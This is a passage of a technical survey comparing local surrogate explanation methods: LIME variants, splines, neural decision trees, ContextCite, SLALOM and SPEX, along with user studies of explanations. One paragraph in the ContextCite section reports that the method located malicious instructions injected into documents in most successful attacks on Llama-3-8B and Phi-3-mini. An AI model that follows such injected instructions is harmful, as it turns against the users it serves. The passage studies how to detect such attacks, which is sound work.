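The squared terms let the effect of a numerical feature be curved. They add nothing for on/off features, because $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. For those features, the product terms allow exact fits of AND, which is $z_1 z_2$, and exclusive-or, which is $z_1 + z_2 - 2 z_1 z_2$.

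Including every pair adds many terms. An image with 72 patches has 2,556 pairs, often more than the number of copies, so the choice between ridge and LASSO matters again. The pairwise terms also make the explanation harder to read. In the formula for exclusive-or, each feature has a coefficient of 1, but its effect is $1 - 2 = -1$ when the other feature is present.

The reported gains from curvature are modest. *QLIME* (Bramhall, Horn and colleagues, 2020) used a quadratic surrogate to explain a model that predicts whether a staffing company will place a candidate. The surrogate's mean squared error was 3.8% lower than LIME's for successful predictions and 2.9% lower for unsuccessful ones. If a linear surrogate had an R² of 0.50, reducing its mean squared error by 3.8% would raise the R² to 0.52.

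### HF-LIME: straight lines with bends

HF-LIME, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu present in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS. The building block is a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other:

$$(x - t)_+ = \max(0,\, x - t).$$

A MARS surrogate adds up hinges with different thresholds and can multiply them to represent interactions. For example, if a predicted risk stays flat until age 50 and then rises steadily, one hinge at 50 reproduces it exactly. The fitting procedure searches the data for useful thresholds and adds terms step by step.

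HF-LIME also changes the sampling. Like GLIME, it samples nearby points directly. It draws them from a ball around the input, with distances that follow the kernel. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate. Comparing LIME with LEMON therefore mainly shows the effect of the sampling, and comparing LEMON with HF-LIME shows the effect of the splines.

The experiments covered five datasets, three kinds of black-box model and six kernel widths, or 90 combinations. Fidelity was measured by the root mean squared error on new samples, so a lower error means higher fidelity. LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The table gives the errors at LIME's default kernel width for two of the black-box models.

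| Dataset | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Neural network: LIME | Neural network: LEMON | Neural network: HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
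| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

The splines helped with random forests, whose outputs change in steps. For neural networks at this width, they added little on three datasets and did worse than the linear surrogate on breast cancer. The percentages can also exaggerate the benefit. For the neural network on the diabetes data, HF-LIME's error at the narrowest kernel was 93% lower than LEMON's, but the errors were only 0.001 and 0.015, a difference few users would notice in a probability.

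LIME's scores suggest a problem with the baseline. The black-box models output probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5. LIME's error exceeds 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations and reaches 0.985 in one. A linear surrogate fitted and tested on the same region should not do worse than a constant. LIME was probably fitted to samples from a much wider region than the test covered, in which case these figures are weak evidence about linear models. LEMON is the better baseline, and its error never exceeds 0.35.

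HF-LIME shows the user one number per feature instead of the spline. This number is the sum of the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the feature. Suppose the output has a V shape, rising by 1 per unit on both sides of a threshold. The spline has two hinges with coefficients of 1, so the explanation shows 2, although the slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum also includes hinges that are zero at the input. The low error is the spline's, and the bar chart may be no more accurate than a linear surrogate's.

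The paper's claim of greater stability means that the error varies less from one input to another, not that repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation.

### Neural decision trees

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to combine a tree's rules with a smoother fit. Their method, NDT-LIME, published in March 2026, first fits an ordinary tree and converts it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. It then replaces each yes/no split with a gradual transition, $\tanh(\gamma u)$, where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the sharpness. Finally, it trains all the thresholds and leaf values together, which greedy tree fitting can't do.

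They compared it with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight tabular datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black-box model. They also tested ten other LIME variants, including GLIME, whose surrogate is linear. The next table gives fidelity as R².

| Dataset | Linear LIME | Tree | Neural tree | GLIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
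| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The neural tree beat the ordinary tree on every dataset and plain linear LIME on seven. On the diabetes and Ames housing data, linear LIME was far better than the ordinary tree. This would be expected if many features each add something to the output, because a tree needs a new level for each of them. All ten other variants beat the neural tree on Ames housing.

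The next table gives stability across repeated runs and regularity across neighbouring inputs. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | Stability: linear | Stability: tree | Stability: neural tree | Regularity: linear | Regularity: tree | Regularity: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Iris | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.943 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
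| Wine | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forest cover | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.931 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The neural tree was usually a little less stable than the linear surrogate, and clearly less stable on the digits data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can help uncover a more faithful explanation. But a user normally runs the method once and has no way to tell whether that run gave the more faithful explanation.

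The similarity scores for ordinary trees may make them look more stable than they are. A tree's usual importance scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature raised the prediction in one run and lowered it in the next. Two unrelated lists of random positive numbers have a similarity of about 0.75 on this measure, while unrelated lists with mixed signs average about zero.

It is also unclear how well a neural tree's rules describe what it computes. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set $\gamma = 1$ and define the tree for inputs between 0 and 1. Before training, an input 0.2 above a threshold then goes roughly 60% down one branch and 40% down the other. Training can sharpen the splits, but the loss measures only fidelity, so it doesn't require sharp splits. The R² measures the fit of the blended branches, and a rule read from a single path could be less accurate.

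### How much a better linear baseline recovers

The average R² over the eight datasets is 0.51 for linear LIME, 0.60 for the tree, 0.66 for GLIME and 0.75 for the neural tree. Changing the sampling thus raised R² more than replacing the linear surrogate with an ordinary tree did. GLIME beat the ordinary tree on six of the eight datasets. About 70% of the neural tree's lead over GLIME comes from California housing.

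BayLIME is an even closer comparison because Bouyahia and Kalogeratos ran it with the same sampling and weighting as linear LIME and without prior knowledge, so it differed mainly in its penalty. It averaged 0.60, the same as the tree. On the digits data it scored 0.48, twice linear LIME's 0.24.

A penalty can't reduce the weighted error on the samples used for the fit, since least squares already minimises it. The improvement must therefore come from the unweighted R², scoring on new samples or some other difference in the set-up. The paper's definition of fidelity doesn't specify whether the samples are new. This matters most for the flexible surrogates, which can overfit the samples they were trained on. The experiments also don't hold trees and linear surrogates to the same size limit, so the extra fidelity may partly reflect longer explanations.

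One supporting result is also hard to reconcile with the main table. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos made the black-box network deeper, linear LIME's R² often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. But their main experiment used four hidden layers, and linear LIME's R² was never below 0.24.

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) shows that better samples can correct a linear surrogate that seems to have failed because of curvature. Botari and colleagues trained a network to predict the distance along a spiral from a point's two coordinates. At the point (0, 8) the spiral runs almost horizontally, so the horizontal coordinate should matter most. LIME ranked the vertical coordinate higher because many of its samples lay off the spiral, where the network had no training data. When Botari and colleagues sampled close to the real data, a linear surrogate ranked the horizontal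 coordinate higher and gave it the right sign. Their software can also fit a local tree, but this example did not need one.

Weak baselines are common in this literature. Knab and colleagues found code for only about half of the variants they surveyed, and they note that many papers compare a new method only with the original LIME. A new surrogate can then look better because of its sampling, tuning or extra parameters.

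### A comparison that can't isolate the tree

Thombre (2024), in *Comparison of decision trees with Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME) technique*, set out to show that decision trees explain support vector regression, a method that can fit curved relationships, better than LIME does. Thombre made three runs on each of five datasets, using different columns each time, and the trees had a lower error than LIME in 13 of the 15 runs. Thombre attributes this to the trees' ability to capture non-linear patterns.

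But he also fitted an ordinary linear regression, which beat LIME in 11 of the 15 runs. Linear regression can't capture non-linear patterns either, so linearity alone can't explain LIME's poor results. The difference between trees and linear regression was not statistically significant.

The design explains part of this, because the trees and the linear regression were fitted to the black-box model's predictions across a whole dataset, while LIME fitted a new surrogate around each row using artificial samples. The comparison changes the type of model, the region and the data at once. Thombre also compared errors row by row, but this doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

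In one run on computer hardware data, the linear regression matched the black-box model with an error of only 0.012, so the model was almost exactly linear there. The tree's error was 6.89 and LIME's was 18.43. A local linear surrogate that used the raw columns should also have matched the model closely, so LIME's division of columns into ranges, or its settings, must have caused most of its error.

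The yacht data give better evidence for trees. In all three runs, the tree's error was between 1.4 and 1.9, compared with 5.3 to 7.5 for LIME and about 9 for linear regression. The black-box model was evidently far from linear on this dataset, and a tree described it much better than a single linear model did. None of the surrogates was a well-tuned local linear model, so it remains open whether a tree would beat that too.

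### The families side by side

The stability figures in the table below are ranges across Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's eight datasets. For the other families, the table gives the main source of variation between runs.

| Family | What the user gets | Interactions it can represent | Stability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One signed weight per feature | None | 0.98 to 1.00 | One quick regression |
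| Decision tree | Conditions, a predicted value and counterfactuals | Any that fit within its depth, though greedy fitting can miss exclusive-or | 0.96 to 1.00, probably from importances without signs | Many leaves when many features add up |
| Rule (Anchors) | Conditions that are enough for the prediction, with precision and coverage | Any combination that guarantees the prediction | Near-ties between rules can change the result | Repeated queries, taking seconds to minutes |
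| Quadratic | Weights for features, squares and pairs | Pairs, if it includes products | More coefficients to estimate from the same samples | Terms grow with the square of the number of features |
| Spline (HF-LIME) | One total per feature, which hides the bends | Products of hinges, up to a chosen limit | The selected thresholds can change with the samples | A stepwise search for thresholds |
| Neural decision tree | Feature weights or approximate rules | Any that fit within its depth, with gradual transitions | 0.82 to 1.00 | Training a small network for every explanation |

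## Experiments on language models

On a small table of data, a surrogate can use thousands of queries because each one takes almost no compute. Explaining a language model's answer to a question about a long document is harder because the document may contain a hundred sentences or several hundred words, and each query is a full pass through a large network. This limits the number of queries, so a more flexible surrogate may be impossible to fit even if it would describe the black-box model better.

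### ContextCite: LASSO coefficients as citations

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a linear surrogate to find which sentences of a document led a language model to its answer. An ordinary citation points to text that supports a statement. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, no text supports it, but ContextCite should still identify the misread sentence. The method has five steps:

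1. The language model answers the question with the whole document as context, and the program stores the answer.
2. The program splits the context into sentences, which are the interpretable features.
3. It makes between 32 and 256 shortened contexts, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
4. For each shortened context, it computes the probability $p$ that the model would give the stored answer. It doesn't need a new answer, because the model already assigns a probability to every next word. It then converts $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
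5. It fits a LASSO regression to the log-odds, with an alpha of 0.01. The sentences with the largest coefficients become the citations.

The program explains one sentence of a longer answer using the probability of that sentence given the preceding part of the answer. It uses the same queries for every sentence.

This method is similar to LIME but uses no kernel, so it weights all shortened contexts equally. The coefficients therefore describe how the answer depends on the context when about half of it is missing.

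Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". The context has five sentences. The first gives the date, the fourth mentions a ceremony in the early 1930s, and the other three are about tolls, paint and traffic. Without any context, the log-odds of "1932" are −4. The first sentence adds 5, the fourth adds 2 and the others add nothing.

Five sentences allow only 32 combinations, so the program could try them all. Least squares would then recover the coefficients 5 and 2 exactly. LASSO's soft thresholding would subtract 0.04 from each, leaving 4.96 and 1.96, and give the other three sentences zero. The program would cite the first sentence, then the fourth.

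The example also shows why the surrogate predicts log-odds. With the first sentence present, deleting the fourth lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.73. With the first sentence absent, it lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.02. The drops in probability differ (0.22 and 0.10), but both are a drop of 2 in log-odds, so one coefficient can represent them.

### Why 32 queries can be enough

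In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite uses only 32 shortened contexts. That is too few for least squares to have a unique solution, but LASSO can still give a useful explanation if only a few sentences matter.

To see how many sentences in a context affect a model's output, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. With few queries, LASSO predicted the log-odds for new shortened contexts more accurately than least squares.

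They explain this with a standard result for sparse regression. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of queries only needs to grow in proportion to $k \log d$, which agrees with the query bounds for sparse explanations.

In the Antarctica example, the predicted and actual log-odds form four clusters, one for each way of keeping or removing two important sentences. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so the linear surrogate fitted well.

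The main experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, news summaries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of deleting random sets of sentences.

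With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives: deleting one sentence at a time, adding up the network's attention weights, measuring gradients, and comparing the meaning of each sentence with the answer. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. A more limited test on Llama-3-70B, again with 32 queries, also favoured ContextCite.

Malicious instructions hidden in a document are particularly easy for a sparse surrogate to identify, since one sentence changes the whole answer. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a similarly small set of computer-generated ones.

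With single words as features, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, but it predicted the effects of random deletions less accurately than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer can depend on many words and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

### Either sentence, or both

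Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, because the answer then changes only if all of them are missing. A question that needs two facts causes the opposite problem, since the answer changes if either is missing.

The coefficients of a linear surrogate don't distinguish a case where either of two sentences is enough for the model to answer from one where it needs both. Suppose the log-odds of the answer are 3 when the input contains enough information and −3 when it doesn't. The table gives the log-odds and the least-squares fits for both cases when each sentence is present half the time.

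| Sentence A | Sentence B | Either is enough | Linear fit | Both are needed | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | −3 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| present | absent | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| absent | present | 3 | 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| present | present | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Both fits give each sentence a coefficient of 3 and have an R² of 2/3. They differ only in the intercept, which a list of citations doesn't show, so the user would see the same two citations in both cases. But deleting sentence A would leave the answer unchanged in the first case and destroy it in the second.

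Deleting one sentence at a time would distinguish the case where both sentences are needed from the case where either is enough. But when either is enough, neither deletion changes anything, so both sentences score zero. ContextCite gives both sentences nonzero coefficients, but these shrink as more sentences state the same fact. With five such sentences, each coefficient is about 0.4.

### Can a transformer be additive?

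In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) make a more general case against linear surrogates. They prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't represent functions that give each word a weight and add the weights up, except for trivial ones such as constants.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive function gives 1.5 for "perfect" and 3 for "perfect perfect". A transformer combines words through attention, which takes a weighted average of one vector per word, with weights that sum to 1. The average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output is the same whether the word appears once or ten times. Further layers don't change this, because they also receive identical vectors.

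The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each word's position in a real transformer. With them, a network could in principle count the repetitions, but Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of a reasonable size can't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained unmodified versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose log-odds were exactly the sum of the word weights. When they tested these networks on repetitions of "perfect", the outputs hardly changed with length. A simple network without attention learned the sum well.

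However, the theorem is about exact agreement on texts of every length, while a local surrogate only has to approximate the model on altered versions of one text. If a model averages the values of 100 words, a linear surrogate based on single deletions would underestimate the effect of deleting ten words by about 9%, which may be acceptable, and the effect of deleting fifty by about half. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure how well a linear surrogate fits, especially when the samples are missing many words. It doesn't contradict the good fits that Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for whole sentences.

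### SLALOM: two numbers per word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that copies the averaging. SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model) gives each word $i$ a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and predicts the log-odds as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

A word's value is the prediction for that word on its own, and its importance determines how much the word counts beside other words. Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, while "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 3. "The" alone gives 1, but "the awful" gives −2.8, because "awful" has about 20 times the weight of "the". In a real film review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but a very low importance.

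To test fidelity, the researchers deleted up to ten random words from a text and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method in a comparison that included LIME and KernelSHAP. The best-performing version of SLALOM was fitted to texts with a few words deleted, like the test texts. If LIME used its standard sampling, which deletes far more words, part of SLALOM's advantage came from its samples rather than its functional form.

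The advantage was much smaller in a test that used only the ranking of the words. Averaged over the three networks, SLALOM and SHAP both had an error score of 0.032, compared with 0.094 for LIME. Most of this gap came from GPT-2. On BERT, LIME scored 0.024 and SLALOM scored 0.023.

SLALOM can also represent only a limited kind of interaction, in which each word reduces the weight of the others. Its prediction is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest word values in the text. For example, if "not" and "bad" are each negative on their own, SLALOM can't predict a positive score for "not bad".

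The fidelity results come from networks released in 2018 and 2019. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, which has 7 billion parameters, but there they tested whether SLALOM's scores matched the words people had marked as relevant. They gave only a proof of concept for GPT-4o.

### SPEX: searching for interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adds the interaction terms that linear explanations lack. Its main example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that assign one number to each word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX gives a positive score to the interaction between them.

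Its surrogate is a sum of parity terms. The parity term for a set of words is +1 if an even number of them are present and −1 if an odd number are. Write $\chi_A$ for the term of word A and $\chi_{AB}$ for the term of the pair. A model that outputs 1 only if A and B are both present is then exactly

$$\tfrac14\,(1 - \chi_A - \chi_B + \chi_{AB}).$$

Each of the three terms after the 1 accounts for a third of the variance, and a linear surrogate can represent all but the last. Exclusive-or is $\tfrac12(1 - \chi_{AB})$, which has no linear terms for the surrogate to fit.

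The important sets of words are hard to find because a text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five, too many to give each one a column in a LASSO regression. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few sets matter, and choose which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to repair garbled messages. They can then identify the important sets from the pattern of changes in the output, without searching through all of them. For 100 words, this takes roughly 20,000 queries.

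The SPEX experiments measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. The language models were DistilBERT for film reviews and a compressed version of Llama-3.2-3B for HotpotQA and DROP. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that assign one number to each feature. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

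SPEX's agreement with the annotations can confirm that it found the right sentences, but not that the model combined them in the way SPEX describes. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a set of passages, not the interactions between them. It also notes that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. A list of single words would not have suggested this so clearly, but this is only one example, with no measurement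 of fidelity.

### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as a search tool

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by assuming more about the interactions. They observed that important interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if three words matter together, some pairs and single words among them usually matter too. In film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also among the most important.

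ProxySPEX masks random sets of features and fits gradient boosted trees to the language model's outputs. Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a tree that has split on one word can easily detect a second word that matters only when the first is present. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into parity terms and keeps the strongest. About 200 terms are usually enough. It can also refit those terms by regression if this reduces the error on held-out samples.

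The boosted trees, of which there may be 5,000, are used only to find the interactions, and the user never sees them. K-LASSO similarly uses LASSO to find features and then refits a model on them. Like other greedy trees, boosted trees have trouble with exclusive-or. They did badly in a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no lower-order effects to guide the trees to them.

The comparison with LASSO used the same number of queries for each method, either $2n\log_2 n$, $4n\log_2 n$, $6n\log_2 n$ or $8n\log_2 n$ for $n$ features. Butler and colleagues chose LASSO's penalty by cross-validation, so it was a reasonably strong baseline. They report that SHAP can have an R² below zero on the same kind of test, so SHAP poorly represents linear surrogates in general.

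ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and the gap grew with the number of queries because LASSO stopped improving. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger numbers of queries. In another test, removing the features selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by LASSO.

The query budget limits what these experiments imply for ContextCite. For 98 sentences, the smallest budget tested is about 1,300 queries, or 40 times the 32 that ContextCite used. The experiments don't show that interactions help with only 32 queries, and LASSO's early lead over SPEX suggests that a surrogate with too many possible terms can do worse.

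The second is the scale of the output. For question answering, SPEX and ProxySPEX use perplexity, which is based on the answer's log-probability rather than its log-odds. This alone can create interactions. In the bridge example, the effects are exactly additive in log-odds, but in log-probability the fourth sentence adds 0.26 when the first is present and 1.89 when it is absent. The choice of scale matters most for short answers the model is confident about, and the prompts asked for answers as short as possible. Some of the gain on these datasets might therefore disappear with ContextCite's target. The film reviews don't have this problem, because their output was already on a suitable scale.

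Third, the experiments were small. They used 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of the other datasets. For HotpotQA, the main text names Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B. In either case, no model in the comparison had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Comparisons from 2026

Newer work supports modeling interactions when there are enough queries. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) studies two kinds of surrogate: boosted trees and a linear regression with extra columns for combinations of features. The method computes the interactions from the surrogate and, where useful, corrects them with an estimate based on the surrogate's remaining errors. On 54 datasets, including language tasks, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression that includes the interactions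 as explicit terms.

Thies and colleagues describe the linear version as often competitive when the list of combinations is short, but impractical when there are many features or the combinations are large. They measure error as the distance from the true interaction values, not by how well a short explanation predicts the output. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, and most documents have more sentences than that.

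*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) compared linear surrogates with nonlinear ones that can represent pairwise effects. The features were larger units than sentences, either training tasks or examples in a prompt. The nonlinear surrogates had a 25% higher correlation with the true effect of leaving one item out, and using them to choose prompt examples and training tasks improved results by 40%. One would expect interactions in this setting, because examples in a prompt often repeat or complement one another.

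*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) models a language model's choices between options that differ in four attributes. Its surrogates include a linear, additive model and a smoothed lookup table, which can represent any interaction among the attributes. The main measures of agreement with the language model differed only slightly between these two surrogates, but the attribute identified as decisive differed more often. Two surrogates can therefore predict choices about equally well and still explain them differently.

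ContextCite is still used as a baseline. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 queries for a median of 77 sentences, so the fit relies on sparsity, as in the Antarctica example. Each explanation takes 64 passes through the model, compared with one for methods based on attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had noticed that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source in the document for the second sentence, because it follows from the first. *Tokengeist* addresses this problem by also applying ContextCite recursively.

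Another problem is that deleting the supporting sentence has little effect when the model can answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this as a test, and its version of ContextCite attributes the answer to knowledge stored in the model if no part of the context has a positive coefficient.

Many commercial models return only text, so a user can't compute the probability of a stored answer. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to score how well sentences in a prompt match sentences in the response, then train a second network to select the influential ones. Once trained, the networks need no further queries to the language model, and LASSO's absolute-value penalty keeps the selections short. But the first network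 is too complicated to read, so the user has to trust one neural network to explain another.

It is still unclear how the families compare on the strongest current models. ContextCite includes results for Llama-3-70B, but the direct comparison between ProxySPEX and LASSO only covers models up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might combine distant facts more often, which would favour explanation models with interactions, or they might cope better with missing text, which would make redundancy more common.

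### Choosing a surrogate for text

A sparse linear surrogate is good enough when the features are sentences, only a few of them matter, and the user wants to know where an answer came from. It is also the only family of surrogates with good evidence at 32 to 256 queries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few held-out shortened contexts, which takes little computation and would reveal many failures.

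Interactions matter more when the features are words, since negation and idiom depend on combinations of words, and when the user wants to know what would happen if several parts of the input changed together. In these cases, ProxySPEX is a better choice than LASSO if the user can make at least a thousand queries and can interpret the interactions. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

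Checking interactions among a short list of cited sentences often doesn't require a full search. When LASSO has picked two sentences, two more queries, each deleting one of them, show whether the answer needs both or whether either is enough. For five sentences, testing all 32 combinations while leaving the rest of the context in place reveals every interaction among them. This doubles the number of queries in the smallest ContextCite run, but it can't recover a sentence that LASSO missed because its effect appeared only in combination with others.

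## Studies with people

A surrogate can match the black-box model closely and still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to people along with a task, such as choosing between two models, predicting a model's next output or deciding on a loan.

### Finding a bad model with LIME

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to choose between two classifiers that separated Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups. One relied on clues that exist only in those posts, such as header words and the names of frequent posters. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the other's training data. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by the usual test score would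 have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

In each version of the test, 100 workers each saw explanations of six documents, with at most six words per explanation. Workers were good at picking the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method that LIME also outperformed in the recall test. They also did better when the program chose documents that together covered many important words than when it chose documents at random.

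A second group of workers helped improve the worse classifier. Each worker read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that should not matter, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, accuracy on the religious web pages had risen, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

The best-known test used photographs of huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to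 25. The study had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the explanations may not account for the whole change.

None of these tests compared model families. The workers saw words chosen in different ways, and the students saw either LIME's explanations or none. A rule such as "if there is snow, predict wolf" might have worked as well as a linear explanation.

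### The Anchors test

Two years later, Ribeiro and colleagues compared linear explanations with rules. Their 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student looked at ten predictions, then tried to predict the black-box model's output for ten new rows. They tried ten more after reading one explanation, and another ten after reading a second. Each student used LIME for one dataset and Anchors for the other. The students also predicted a model's answers to questions about two images, with a single round of explanations for each. LIME's explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

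The students answered only when they were very confident, and otherwise chose "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions they answered and the share of those answers that were correct.

| Task | Round | LIME: answered | LIME: correct | Anchors: answered | Anchors: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | first | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Income | second | 79% | 90% | 62% | 87% |
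| Reoffending | first | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Reoffending | second | 63% | 73% | 45% | 96% |
| First image | only | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Second image | only | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

With anchors, the students' answers were reliable, and they were faster in every comparison. On the income data they took 13 seconds per prediction after one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many said applying a rule was easier than combining weights. LIME could make people overconfident. For the first image, students without any explanation answered 40% of the questions and got 62% of those right. With LIME they answered 72% and got 58% of those right.

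The result depends on how the answers are scored, though. Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all questions that people answered correctly, and this share was higher with LIME in all six comparisons. If the students had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know", then after one explanation they would have answered about 72% of the income questions correctly with anchors and 66% with LIME, but about 62% of the reoffending questions with anchors and 77% with LIME. Anchors are better for someone who can decline to answer, such as a doctor who can order another test, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better for someone who has to answer every time.

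### When everyone has to answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every question. They also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true answer instead of the model's. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 usable responses in 39 tests.

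People took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, and predicted its output for an altered version of the input. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations.

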